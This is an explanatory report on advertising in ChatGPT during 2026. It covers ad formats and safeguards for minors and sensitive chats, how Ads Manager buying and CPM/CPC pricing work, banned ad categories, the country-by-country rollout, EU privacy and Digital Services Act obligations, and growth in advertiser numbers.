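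The original ad card appears below a reply, but the new visual ads fill some of the time users spend waiting (Schoon, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, 2026). OpenAI planned to begin with image generation. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) illustrated the format with grocery ads that had product pictures and "Learn more" buttons. The company said it would label the ads and keep them separate from the image the user had requested, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

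Three weeks later, OpenAI opened a multi-image format to advertisers in Ads Manager. A clothing shop could use it to show one jacket from several angles or several jackets from a collection, but every picture in the ad links to the same page. The only button available is "Learn more".

In a spring interview published as *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, an OpenAI advertising executive said that people use ChatGPT differently from other platforms and that OpenAI wanted its ads to be "very native", meaning that they fit naturally into a conversation. However, users depend more on the label to recognize an ad when it fits closely into its surroundings.

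### Where ads do not appear

OpenAI uses the age information on the account and, where available, a prediction of the user's age to keep ads away from users under 18. The prediction can catch a teenager who gave a false birth date, but it may also miss some minors and wrongly exclude some adults. OpenAI cannot check account information for someone who is logged out, which helps explain why it requires ads for logged-out users to suit all ages.

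The ban on ads near sensitive topics, such as health and politics, applies to users of every age. OpenAI describes the ban more broadly on its current help page for advertisers than it did in its February announcement. It says it places ads only near safe and appropriate chats, and that its safeguards aim to keep ads out of sensitive user contexts and places that could harm a brand. In October, OpenAI added that it uses guardrails to assess whether a conversation is suitable for advertising and to help keep ads away from people in emotionally vulnerable situations.

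The system has to decide whether a conversation has become sensitive, which is harder than blocking a list of words. A person who asks for a low-salt dinner may prefer the taste or may have just left the hospital. A chat about party planning can turn into one about a divorce. The system can remove an ad as late as the check just before display. OpenAI has not published error rates for these decisions in its advertising announcements or on its help page for advertisers.

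It is also unclear whether a past chat about health could influence an ad in a later chat about something else. In its launch post, OpenAI ruled out ads near health topics but did not address this case. Users can prevent it by turning off the use of past chats and memory for ads.

Advertisers have their own reasons to avoid some conversations. An airline, for example, would not want its ad below an answer about a plane crash. OpenAI lets qualifying advertisers use Negative Phrases to exclude narrow types of placement that conflict with their own policies. It is also developing pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS, which check where ads appear, to evaluate whether placements suit each brand. If the companies publish the results, these could be better evidence than OpenAI's own assurances.

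### How often ads appear

Ad load is the share of ChatGPT's replies that carry an ad. OpenAI did not give a figure in its August announcement, and outside measurements are limited.

Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026) tracked the ads in July. The marketing agency first published its findings on July 15, using three days of data, and later updated them to cover about two weeks. During that period, the share of responses with ads rose significantly and a wider range of brands appeared. The agency warned readers to treat the work as a developing study. Two weeks of data are not enough to establish the typical share of responses with ads for the year.

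Any such measurement depends strongly on which conversations are sampled. A tracker that mostly submits shopping questions will record more ads than one that submits questions about history or computer code. A result from the United States, where the ads have run longest, may also be much higher than the worldwide average.

Ad load also differs from the share of users who see an ad. If a person receives ten replies in a day and one carries an ad, their ad load is 10%, but they still count as a user who saw an ad that day. In March, fewer than 20% of users saw an ad on a given day. The ad load was probably lower than that share, since many of those users would also have received replies without ads.

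Revenue can be used to roughly check how many ads users see. A $1 billion run rate is about $19 million a week. If OpenAI earned $60 per thousand impressions, the price it was asking in January, it would need about 320 million impressions a week. With 1 billion weekly users, that is about one ad per user every three weeks. At a hypothetical $15 per thousand, the average would be about 1.3 ads a week. At either price, the typical user worldwide saw few ads in late August, although these averages include people on ad-free plans and in countries without ads.

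OpenAI also had unsold ad space. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that advertisers were using Magnite's and PubMatic's software to set budgets, place bids and upload ads for ChatGPT. OpenAI still decides which ads appear and where, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026). The new bidders could supply ads for conversations that previously had no suitable one, so users could see more ads without any change to OpenAI's rules.

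## How does a business buy ads through Ads Manager, and what does it pay?

A business in the United States can now buy ChatGPT ads with a credit card and a daily budget of $25. In February 2026, OpenAI was asking advertisers for a minimum commitment of about $200,000. It lowered the minimum during the pilot and removed it on May 5, when it opened Ads Manager to American businesses.

### How the minimum fell

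Shortly before the pilot began, OpenAI confirmed to the trade magazine Adweek that it wanted at least $200,000 from each of a small group of advertisers, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI begins tightly controlled ad test on ChatGPT with US$200,000 minimum buy* (2026). Offers ranged from $100,000 to $250,000, according to Emarketer's *ChatGPT $200K minimums for ad beta signals OpenAI’s push to monetize scale*. Some clients of Adthena, a company that analyzes search advertising, received the $250,000 offer. Adthena's chief executive told Digiday that most of them declined because they did not want to spend that much to find out whether the ads worked.

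By mid-April the minimum was $50,000, according to Digiday's *‘Everything is coming down’*, so the $200,000 and $50,000 figures in different accounts come from different stages of the pilot. In early May, Asad Awan, OpenAI's head of monetization, told reporters that the company was removing the $50,000 requirement too, Axios reported.

OpenAI's May 5 announcement, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), also added cost-per-click (CPC) pricing to the cost-per-thousand-impressions (CPM) pricing the company had used since February. Some pilot advertisers already had the CPC option. The Information had published screenshots of it on April 21, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Offering Cost-Per-Click Ad Campaigns on ChatGPT*. From May, any American business accepted into Ads Manager could pay by the click, without a large commitment.

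### Opening an account and paying

To register, a business signs in with a work email address, adds a logo, enters billing details and completes a verification check, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*. It cannot later change the country, currency or time zone it chooses. Some new accounts can advertise only in their home country until they have spent a certain amount, which OpenAI does not disclose.

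Advertisers pay after their ads run. According to its help page *Billing & Payment*, OpenAI charges the card whenever unpaid spending reaches a threshold, and charges any remaining balance at the end of the month. The threshold can start at $25 and rise as payments succeed. In the page's example, OpenAI bills the first $350 of spending in six charges, two each of $25, $50 and $100. The threshold does not limit spending, so a business that wants to spend less has to lower its campaign budgets. If a charge fails, the ads may stop.

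OpenAI generally does not refund money for ads it has already shown, even if they brought fewer customers than the business expected.

### Setting up a campaign

Ads Manager organizes ads into campaigns and ad groups. A campaign has one objective, one budget and a list of places where its ads may run. Each ad group in the campaign contains ads on one theme. OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads* gives the example of a plumber with one group for emergency repairs and another for preventive maintenance.

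A business chooses views, clicks or conversions as the campaign's objective, which determines how it pays. It then sets either a total budget, which caps spending over the whole campaign, or a daily budget, which is an average. With a daily budget of $25, a campaign can spend up to $50 on a single day but no more than $175 between Sunday and Saturday, according to OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads*. If the campaign spends the $175 by Thursday, its ads may stop until Sunday. With a total budget, Ads Manager paces spending based on the money and time left.

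The minimum daily budget depends on the account's currency. In November it was $25 in the United States, €15 for accounts in euros, £15 in Britain and 725 rupees (roughly $8) in India. This is a much lower barrier than the pilot's minimum, since a business can pause its campaign after a few days.

Since August, eligible new ad groups have defaulted to "Maximize results", in which OpenAI automatically sets bids to get as many clicks or conversions as the budget allows. This strategy does not guarantee a price per click or conversion, according to OpenAI's *Maximize Results Bid Strategy*. To cap the price, an advertiser has to switch to manual bidding. For manual cost-per-click (CPC) campaigns, OpenAI recommends a starting maximum of $3 to $5 per click. *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Ads Bidding Options* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the company planned further changes to its manual options for November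 9, so older guides may not match the current menus.

OpenAI's *Launch Campaigns* recommends 16 to 24 characters for an ad's headline, with a maximum of 50, and 32 to 48 for the description, with a maximum of 100. "Vegetarian meals for six" is 24 characters. The image must be square and no larger than 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. A business with many ads can upload them in a spreadsheet, and since September it has also been able to create ads by writing prompts in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI said.

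### Choosing who sees the ads

Advertisers can use context hints to influence which conversations their ads appear in, and OpenAI recommends detailed hints. For example, "Cushioned everyday running shoes for beginners training for their first 5K" gives the system more information than "running shoes".

Advertisers have firmer control over location and platform. They can choose countries and, in many of them, states, cities or postal codes, so a bakery does not have to pay for views in another city. Campaigns that use product feeds can target only whole countries. Advertisers can also choose among the Android app, the iOS app, and the web on Android, iOS or desktop, so a company that sells an iPhone app could exclude Android.

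Advertisers can also show ads only to a custom audience, such as an uploaded customer list, but at least 25,000 people in that audience must match ChatGPT users. A shop with 2,000 past customers therefore cannot use its list to reach them. It can still exclude them, because exclusions have no such minimum, and spend its money on reaching new customers.

### Review, launch and reporting

OpenAI checks the business, the ad and the landing page before the ad can run. Automated systems, including language models, do most of the checking and pass some cases to human reviewers, according to OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026). The company rejects pages that its systems cannot open.

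New advertisers can start spending earlier than they intended. Ads Manager may not offer start and end dates until a business has published its first campaign, and the ads can go live as soon as they pass review. OpenAI advises businesses that need a specific start date not to publish a campaign just to reach the date settings.

After a campaign launches, Ads Manager reports views, clicks, spending, average prices and, if the business has set up tracking, conversions. View and click counts update about every 15 minutes, but spending can lag by seven or eight hours, so a business may already owe money for a campaign that shows no spending. After the business pauses a campaign, ads may continue to appear for up to 24 hours, and the business pays for them.

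Advertisers learn little about why they paid a particular price. Search Engine Journal's *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* noted in September that Ads Manager has no report on competitors or on how often an ad lost an auction. If the cost of a click doubles, the advertiser cannot easily tell whether rivals bid more or the system rated the ad less relevant.

### Who bears the risk

Suppose a shop expects 0.75% of viewers to click on its ad, and OpenAI shows the ad 100,000 times. At a CPM of $30, the shop pays $3,000 and expects 750 clicks at $4 each. If only 0.5% click, it still pays $3,000 but gets 500 clicks at $6 each. If it had agreed to pay $4 per click instead, it would have paid $2,000 for those 500 clicks, and OpenAI would have earned $1,000 less from the same 100,000 views.

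CPC therefore gives OpenAI a direct reason to show ads to people who are likely to click. Awan told AdExchanger in May that pay-per-click campaigns would encourage the company to improve its relevance and targeting. The shop still bears the risk that people click and then buy nothing.

Outcome-optimized bidding also moves part of that risk to OpenAI. The advertiser can set a bid cap, the most it will bid for a conversion, and the system sets each auction's bid based on the predicted chance of a conversion. In the simplest version, with a cap of $40, the system would bid $4 for a click with a 10% chance of leading to a sale and 40 cents for one with a 1% chance. OpenAI then earns little by sending the advertiser people who are unlikely to buy.

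However, advertisers still pay if the predictions are too optimistic, because OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* rules out charging per conversion. They choose between paying per click (oCPC) and per thousand impressions (oCPM).

| Objective and billing | What the advertiser pays for | Main risk left with the advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| Views (CPM) | Impressions | People ignore the ad |
| Clicks (CPC) | Clicks | People click but do not buy |
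| Conversions (oCPC) | Clicks | The system overestimates how many people who click will buy |
| Conversions (oCPM) | Impressions | The system overestimates how many viewers will buy |

In late May, Digiday's *OpenAI turns on cost-per-action ads inside ChatGPT* reported that select advertisers could pay only when a user took a chosen action. That conflicts with OpenAI's current rules. Either OpenAI tested this option and dropped it, or Digiday confused what advertisers bid on with what they are charged for. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI's developer guide describes a "CPA bid" (cost per action) that affects the auction, while the advertiser still pays per click.

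OpenAI encourages advertisers to pay for impressions in conversion campaigns, warning that choosing clicks "will lower your conversions". With impression billing, the system also looks for people who might see the ad and buy later without clicking. That may find more customers, but the advertiser then pays even when people ignore the ad. In early August, conversion campaigns charged only by the click, according to AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI said that CPC and outcome-optimized bidding made up most campaigns, so most campaigns were probably paying by the click at that time.

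### Reported prices

OpenAI publishes no average prices, and the figures available from agencies, advertisers and reporters vary widely. Brainlabs, an advertising agency, described CPMs in June. Search Engine Journal collected results that advertisers had published by September. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) gave a much lower click price for one account in November.

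| Date in 2026 | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February | $60 CPM | Emarketer |
| Mid-April | $45 average CPM at one agency; $25 to $35 through the technology partner Criteo | Digiday |
| June | $25 to $35 average CPM, within a range of $15 to $60 | Brainlabs |
| By September 8 | Average CPC of $4.41 for an online retailer and $9.89 for the software company Synter; CPM above $65 for the web host Hostinger | Search Engine Journal |
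| November 2 | $1.72 CPC for one account | Rijo |
| November | Minimum daily budget of 725 rupees in India | OpenAI |

Prices fell quickly in the spring. Digiday pointed out that ChatGPT did not yet have a live auction in April, so lower bids could not explain the drop. The price and the minimum spend both came down as OpenAI opened the ads to more businesses. Netflix's prices also fell after it introduced ads in 2022, from a CPM of $55–$65 to $20–$30 within a year.

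Prices did not fall for every advertiser. Hostinger was paying more than the original $60 CPM after spending nearly $70,000 on its test. In late August, AdExchanger cited an Adweek report that advertisers were pushing back on high CPMs. Prices also vary by country. Synter paid an average of $5.10 per click in Britain, $10.62 in the United States and $22.89 in New Zealand, though New Zealand supplied few of its clicks.

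Even $25 was expensive compared with Facebook and Instagram. Digiday cited average CPMs of $4.82 on Facebook, $7.63 on Instagram and $39.19 on LinkedIn, whose advertisers pay more to reach professionals. By those figures, ChatGPT's launch price was about 12 times Facebook's, while The Information had put it at three times Meta's average. Such averages depend heavily on which countries and ads they include.

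The recommended bid of $3 to $5 is a suggested maximum for a new campaign, not a typical price. One account averaged $1.72, while Synter averaged $9.89. Search Engine Journal noted that advertisers who use automatic bidding don't set a maximum bid.

### What $1,000 buys

A small shop with $1,000 could pay for views or clicks. At a CPM of $30, the middle of the June average from Brainlabs, it would get about 33,300 views. At the online retailer's CPC of $4.41, it would get about 227 clicks. The two cost the same at a click rate of:

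break-even click rate = CPM ÷ (1,000 × CPC) = $30 ÷ (1,000 × $4.41) = 0.68%

If more than 0.68% of viewers click, paying for views is cheaper. If fewer do, paying for clicks is cheaper.

| Click rate | Clicks from $1,000 at $30 CPM | Cost per click at $30 CPM | Clicks from $1,000 at $4.41 CPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 133 | $7.50 | 227 |
| 0.68% | 227 | $4.41 | 227 |
| 1% | 333 | $3.00 | 227 |

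Search Engine Roundtable's *Similarweb Data* (2026) reported in May that the overall click rate for ChatGPT ads, as measured by the analytics company Similarweb, was also 0.68%. The top quarter reached 1%. At these prices, clicks on an average ad would cost the same whether the advertiser paid per click or per view, and an ad with a higher click rate would get cheaper clicks by paying per view. Brainlabs found this in its own campaigns and advised against CPC because it considered the way CPC works too opaque to trust.

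A new advertiser does not know its click rate, which is a good reason to start with CPC. But when an advertiser bids by the click, an ad that few people click on is less likely to win auctions, so the shop might struggle to spend its $1,000.

The result also depends on local prices. At Synter's average of $9.89 per click, the money would buy only 101 clicks, and the break-even rate against a $30 CPM would fall to 0.30%.

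At the minimum budget of $25 a day, $1,000 lasts 40 days and buys five or six clicks a day at $4.41 each. If a hypothetical 2% of those visitors bought something, the business would get four or five orders over the 40 days and pay about $220 in advertising for each. A business that sells kitchens could still make a profit, but one that sells cookbooks would lose money on each order.

### Buying through agencies and technology partners

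Ads Manager is one of several ways to buy ChatGPT ads. In May, OpenAI named four large advertising groups that could buy ads for their clients: Dentsu, Omnicom, Publicis and WPP. It also named five technology partners: Adobe, Criteo, Kargo, Pacvue and StackAdapt. Magnite and PubMatic joined as technology partners in the fall.

These partners let a business manage ChatGPT ads in software it already uses for other advertising. According to Quartz (2026), the partners handle budgets, bids and the ads themselves, but they cannot decide where an ad appears or access conversations. In September, OpenAI also connected its ad tools to Shopify, which many small businesses use to run online stores, and to HubSpot, which companies use to keep track of customers.

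Partners and OpenAI's sales staff have often provided access before self-serve buying was available. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced an expansion to 31 European countries, where businesses at first had to use one of those routes.

Larger clients that buy through OpenAI's sales staff can pay by invoice instead of by card. Invoiced accounts can also set a daily spending limit across all their campaigns, which businesses paying by card cannot do. OpenAI's advertising terms require agencies to check that each client legally exists, has any licenses it needs and is not under sanctions.

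### Businesses and products that may not advertise

OpenAI mainly accepts ads for household and consumer goods, local services, travel, entertainment, education and digital products. It excludes or restricts many other categories:

| Category | Rule as of November 20, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dating and adult services | Not allowed |
| Alcohol, tobacco and vaping | Not allowed |
| Gambling | Not allowed, though a casino hotel may advertise its rooms |
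| Politics and government | Not allowed, including public service announcements |
| Cannabis and psychedelics | Not allowed |
| Jobs and housing | No individual listings; listing websites may advertise in general terms |
| Healthcare | Approved US advertisers in certain categories, such as dental care and health insurance |
| Financial services | Approved US advertisers in certain categories, such as credit cards and mortgages; other countries only with OpenAI's approval |
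| Legal services | Licensed professionals in the US |

The rules also cover the page an ad links to. A food delivery company, for instance, may advertise dinner but may not link to a page that sells wine. Ads cannot link directly to a messaging chat, so a seller who takes orders only through WhatsApp would first need a website or public profile that OpenAI can review.

OpenAI has changed these rules several times. Until April, it automatically kept ads out of all conversations that involved medical, legal or financial advice. It still keeps them out of sensitive ones, such as those about a user's serious illness or urgent legal trouble. In August, it began to allow ads for legal services in the United States, so a law firm's ad might now appear when someone asks ChatGPT an ordinary question about a contract.

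In September, OpenAI clarified that it could also reject ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position. It could use that rule to reject an ad for a rival chatbot, even if the ad met every other requirement.

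## In which countries do the ads run, and how do the rules differ?

By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT Ads have been available in 89 countries since October 21, 2026. The ads ran only in the United States until April and in only nine countries until late August, so most of the expansion took about two months. The product is largely the same everywhere. The main exception is Europe, where OpenAI started without using people's past chats to choose ads.

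### The order of expansion

A launch in a new country involves three dates: when users first see ads, when advertisers can buy them through OpenAI's sales staff or an agency, and when local businesses can buy them directly in Ads Manager. Many of the conflicts between published dates arise because sources mix these up.

| Market | Users first saw ads | Sales staff and agencies | Self-serve buying |
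|---|---|---|---|
| United States | February 9 | February 9 | May 5 |
| Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Mid-April | Mid-April | By June 19 |
| United Kingdom | By June 6 | By June 6 | June 19–22 |
| Japan, South Korea | June 22 | June 22 | By July |
| Mexico, Brazil | August 11–17 | August 11–17 | By September 24 |
| 31 European countries | August 24 | August 24 | August 31 |
| India | August 27 | August 27 | August 31 |
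| Middle East and North Africa | No date announced | No date announced | August 31 |
| Southeast Asia and Taiwan | September 23 | September 23 | September 23 |

OpenAI did not announce separate dates for agency buying in the earlier markets. For those markets, the table uses the dates the ads began, on the assumption that agencies supplied the first ads. The April date comes from The Keyword, a marketing news site.

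American advertisers could select Britain in Ads Manager from about June 2, while British businesses still had to go through a sales representative, according to Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules*. PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads go live in the UK* (2026) dates the British launch to June 6, when Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice president of monetization, announced it on LinkedIn. British businesses got access to Ads Manager about two weeks later.

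On August 11, OpenAI updated its launch post to say that the ads had "now launched" in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. The update summarized launches over the previous two months, though some accounts treat August 11 as the launch date for all five countries. In June, investingLive had listed Britain, Japan and South Korea among seven active test markets.

The reported launch dates for Japan and South Korea also conflict. PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads go live in Japan and South Korea* reported the launch on June 22, but the outlet later gave July 12. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Overview Tab, Expands To Japan & South Korea* (2026) reported that OpenAI emailed advertisers on July 9 to say their campaigns could now reach users in both countries. The later date probably reflects this wider opening to advertisers.

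PPC Land's *OpenAI gains 32 ChatGPT ad markets in 5 days* (2026) dates the ad launch in Brazil and Mexico to August 17, six days after OpenAI described both markets as launched. A gradual rollout could explain the gap.

The ads reached 31 European countries on August 24: the 27 members of the European Union, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. India followed on August 27, according to exchange4media's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Ads in India* (2026). PPC Land gives August 29, but Shomair's claim of 32 new markets in five days fits the earlier date better.

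### The self-serve opening on August 31

OpenAI's help page *Ads Manager Availability* listed seven countries with self-serve access in July: the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. Notebookcheck (2026) found the same seven on August 6, with Brazil and Mexico marked as coming soon.

On August 31, OpenAI opened self-serve buying in three more regions. Its later country list includes the 31 European countries, India, and 15 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, counting Israel and Turkey. If they all opened that day, the number of self-serve countries rose from seven to 54.

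Access to Ads Manager depends on where the company paying for the ads is legally based. A retailer registered in Egypt can use it because Egypt is on the list of eligible countries. A company registered in an unlisted country cannot, even if its customers live in Egypt.

This rule makes it harder to tell when the ads reached users in the Middle East and North Africa. The technology site tbreak (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no launch date for the United Arab Emirates when it opened self-serve buying there. OpenAI's total of "over 40 countries" that day matches the 41 where ads had already launched, so the total apparently excluded the 15 in this region.

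Minimum budgets also vary. PPC Land found that in August the daily minimum was 40 reais in Brazil and 150 pesos in Mexico. Each is worth very roughly $8, as is India's minimum of 725 rupees. That is about a third of the $25 minimum in the United States.

The addition of 15 countries raised the total from 41 to 56. On September 23, seven Asian markets (Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam) raised it to 63. *OpenAI gains 7 Asian markets for ChatGPT ads, passing 60 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reported that businesses in those seven markets could use Ads Manager from the first day. OpenAI linked its figure of more than 60 countries to the list of places where businesses can buy ads, so the count does not prove that users in every one were seeing them.

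The last known expansion, on October 21, added 26 countries, 14 of them in Latin America, according to The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gives the new total as 89. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported 83, up from 63 in September, but 63 plus 26 is 89, so 83 is probably a mistake.

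### India

India is OpenAI's second-largest market, with more than 100 million weekly users in February, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Ads in India, its second largest market*. OpenAI said in August that the number had doubled in a year. It introduced the Go plan in India first and charges 399 rupees (about $4.40) a month there, compared with $8 in the United States.

WPP and Omnicom were the first agency partners, though the arrangement was not exclusive. OpenAI expected more than 50 brands to start advertising in the launch week. It had planned to open Ads Manager to Indian businesses on September 4 but brought the date forward to August 31.

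India had roughly a tenth of ChatGPT's users, but that does not guarantee much revenue. Advertisers generally pay less to reach people in India than in wealthier countries, and online services earn some of their lowest revenue per user there, according to exchange4media's *India gave ChatGPT users. Can it now give OpenAI ad revenue?* (2026). WPP's media business expects Indian advertisers to spend 2.02 trillion rupees in 2026, 68.1% of it on digital ads. That is about $15 billion for digital, roughly one-twentieth of the $294 billion at which The Keyword put the American digital market in 2025.

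The same article suggested two reasons why OpenAI took so long to bring ads to India, an important market. The first was language. India has 22 official languages, and people often mix Hindi and English in the same message, which makes it harder to judge what they want and whether an ad is suitable. But OpenAI had launched ads three days earlier in 31 European countries, which have more than 20 languages among them, so language alone doesn't convincingly explain the delay. The second reason, low ad revenue per user, fits better with the early launches in Canada, Australia, Britain and Japan. OpenAI has not given a reason.

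India's new data protection rules, published in November 2025, may later affect the ads. They include consent requirements, but most of the rules take effect only around May 2027.

### Consent and personalized ads in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. One basis is consent, which a person must actively give and can later withdraw. Another is "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data without consent when its reasons outweigh the effect on the person.

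OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on the day the ads reached the EU, relies on both:

| Purpose | Information used | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized ads | Current chat, past chats, past interactions with ads, information from advertisers | Consent |
| Generic ads | Current chat, location, time of day, device type | Legitimate interests |
| Reports to advertisers | Ads that users viewed or interacted with | Legitimate interests |

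Consent therefore determines whether OpenAI may personalize the ads, not whether it may show them.

The policy covers the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In an email on August 15, OpenAI told European users that ads would not be personalized at first and that it would ask before personalizing them, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026). In October, OpenAI's help page still listed personalized ads as "not initially available" in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, but did not list the United Kingdom as an exception.

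A nut allergy that someone in Munich mentioned months ago cannot influence an ad unless they mention it again in the current chat. European advertisers therefore depend more on how well their ads and context hints match a single conversation.

By asking users for consent, OpenAI avoids a dispute that Meta lost. Meta argued that personalized ads were part of its contract with users, and regulators fined it €390 million in January 2023. It then relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, which regulators also rejected after a ruling by the EU's top court. Meta eventually asked for consent, which OpenAI is doing from the start, according to Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe*.

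Consent must also be freely given. In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, found that most services offering only a choice between tracking and payment did not meet this requirement. It recommended a free alternative without ads based on people's behavior. OpenAI's option of generic ads resembles that alternative, because users can refuse personalization without paying or accepting lower message limits.

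Clara Westbrook, a privacy lawyer at Arbor Law, told Digiday that people might still feel pressured to pay if they wanted no ads at all. Her criticism applies more to Go subscribers, who have to change plans to avoid ads, than to Free users, who can turn them off.

The use of legitimate interests as the legal basis for generic ads could also be challenged, because choosing such an ad still involves processing the current chat, which may contain very personal information. The Irish Data Protection Commission would lead any EU investigation, because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin.

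Advertisers also have duties when they track what people do after clicking an ad. OpenAI added consent controls to its Pixel before the European launch, so advertisers can ask visitors for permission before tracking them and stop if they withdraw it. By contrast, American privacy law generally lets companies track people until they object, according to Digiday's *OpenAI starts laying foundations for ChatGPT ads in EU*.

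### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has separate rules for ads on online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. Platforms must label each ad, identify who is behind it and who paid for it, and tell people the main reasons they are seeing it. They may not use profiling to target ads at people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. They also may not target ads at anyone using profiling based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions.

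It is unclear whether these particular rules bind ChatGPT, because the European Commission classifies it as a search engine, not a platform. OpenAI's own rules on labels, minors and sensitive topics address many of the same issues, but OpenAI can change those rules, whereas regulators could enforce a legal duty.

ChatGPT has to meet the stricter requirements for very large services under the EU's Digital Services Act. On August 31, the day OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (Southern, 2026). The designation is based on size and does not mean OpenAI broke the law.

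OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The company must assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, users' well-being, fundamental rights and elections. It must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

The most important new duty for advertising is to keep a public archive. The Act requires very large services to record what each ad contained, who paid for it, when it ran and how many people it reached. Outsiders could then study ChatGPT's European ads without relying on OpenAI's summaries or small samples.

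It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the archive must cover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which only some ChatGPT users use. If someone asks for dinner ideas and ChatGPT answers without searching the web, OpenAI might argue that the duties don't cover an ad below the reply.

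The EU's AI Act could also matter because it bans AI systems that cause significant harm through deliberate manipulation or by exploiting people's vulnerabilities. As the European launch approached, regulators and courts had not fully tested how this ban applies to chatbot ads, according to Hajdari (2026) in *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week*. The ban would be unlikely to cover an ordinary labeled ad for a meal kit, but there would be a stronger case against an ad system that took advantage of a user's distress.

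### Revenue by region

OpenAI has not published its ad revenue by region, but it said on August 31 that advertisers outside the United States represented "a growing share of revenue." That share was almost certain to grow, because the ads had run only in the United States until April.

The statement is about where advertisers are based, which can differ from where people see their ads. If an American hotel chain advertises to people in Britain, its spending counts as American.

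Nearly all the revenue behind the $1 billion run rate came from ads in the first nine countries. The business reached that rate by August 27, when the ads had run in the 31 European countries for no more than four days and were only starting in India.

In an outside count, Adthena identified 7,378 advertisers in a week in mid-July, 60.1% of them in the United States, PPC Land reported. The American share of revenue could be higher or lower, because advertisers spend very different amounts.

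Adthena's data may also miss ads abroad. Adthena found no ads in 169,560 checks of British results in June, although they had launched there early that month. The checks may have missed the ads if Adthena used logged-out sessions. In May, Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* described ads for logged-out users as one of the features that put the American market ahead of others.

The number of countries where the ads run is a poor guide to revenue. It more than doubled between late August and late October, but many of the new countries have low ad prices. Without regional figures, it is impossible to tell how much revenue the expansion has added.

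## Who advertises, and how large is the small-business share?

By late October 2026, more than 100,000 businesses had advertised in ChatGPT, up from about 600 in March. Most are probably small, but large companies may supply most of the revenue. OpenAI calls the small-business share "material" but has not given a percentage. The outside firms that track the ads mainly see the larger buyers.

### From 600 advertisers to 100,000

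OpenAI announced on August 31 that it had "tens of thousands" of advertisers, which meant about 20,000, according to The Information. MediaPost's *The AI Advertising Tipping Point* (2026), a column about a report from New Street Research, put the number at more than 60,000 in October. On October 21, OpenAI announced that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns since the launch.

The counts of 60,000 and 100,000 advertisers may not be comparable. MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026) compared 60,000 advertisers on October 7 with 100,000 two weeks later and predicted more than a million within a year, which fits a steady gain of 40,000 every two weeks. But OpenAI's 100,000 is a cumulative total that includes businesses that tried the ads once and stopped, while MediaPost had described the 60,000 as advertisers "now buying" ads. If that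 description was accurate, the number of active advertisers grew by less than 67%.

Best Buy shows how the two kinds of count differ. The electronics retailer bought 28.3% of the ads that the research firm Sensor Tower tracked in the first week but none by mid-May, according to The AI Ad Economy's *More than 1,400 Brands Have Tested ChatGPT Ads Since Launch*. Best Buy belongs in OpenAI's cumulative total whether or not it advertised again.

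### Large brands came first

OpenAI's sales team and advertising agencies brought in the first customers, and the initial minimum spend of about $200,000 kept most small businesses out. Early advertisers included Best Buy, AT&T, Pottery Barn, Enterprise, Qualcomm and Expedia, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads expand as more brands and trigger patterns emerge*. Similarweb's *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search* adds Target, Ford and Adobe. Many companies of this size buy ads through groups such as WPP, Omnicom, Publicis and Dentsu, so OpenAI could reach many large brands through a few agency groups.

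Sensor Tower saw 30 advertisers in the first week and 117 by March 1. The running total passed 950 at the start of May and reached 1,419 by May 24, about 1% of the roughly 135,000 brands it saw advertising anywhere online in the same period.

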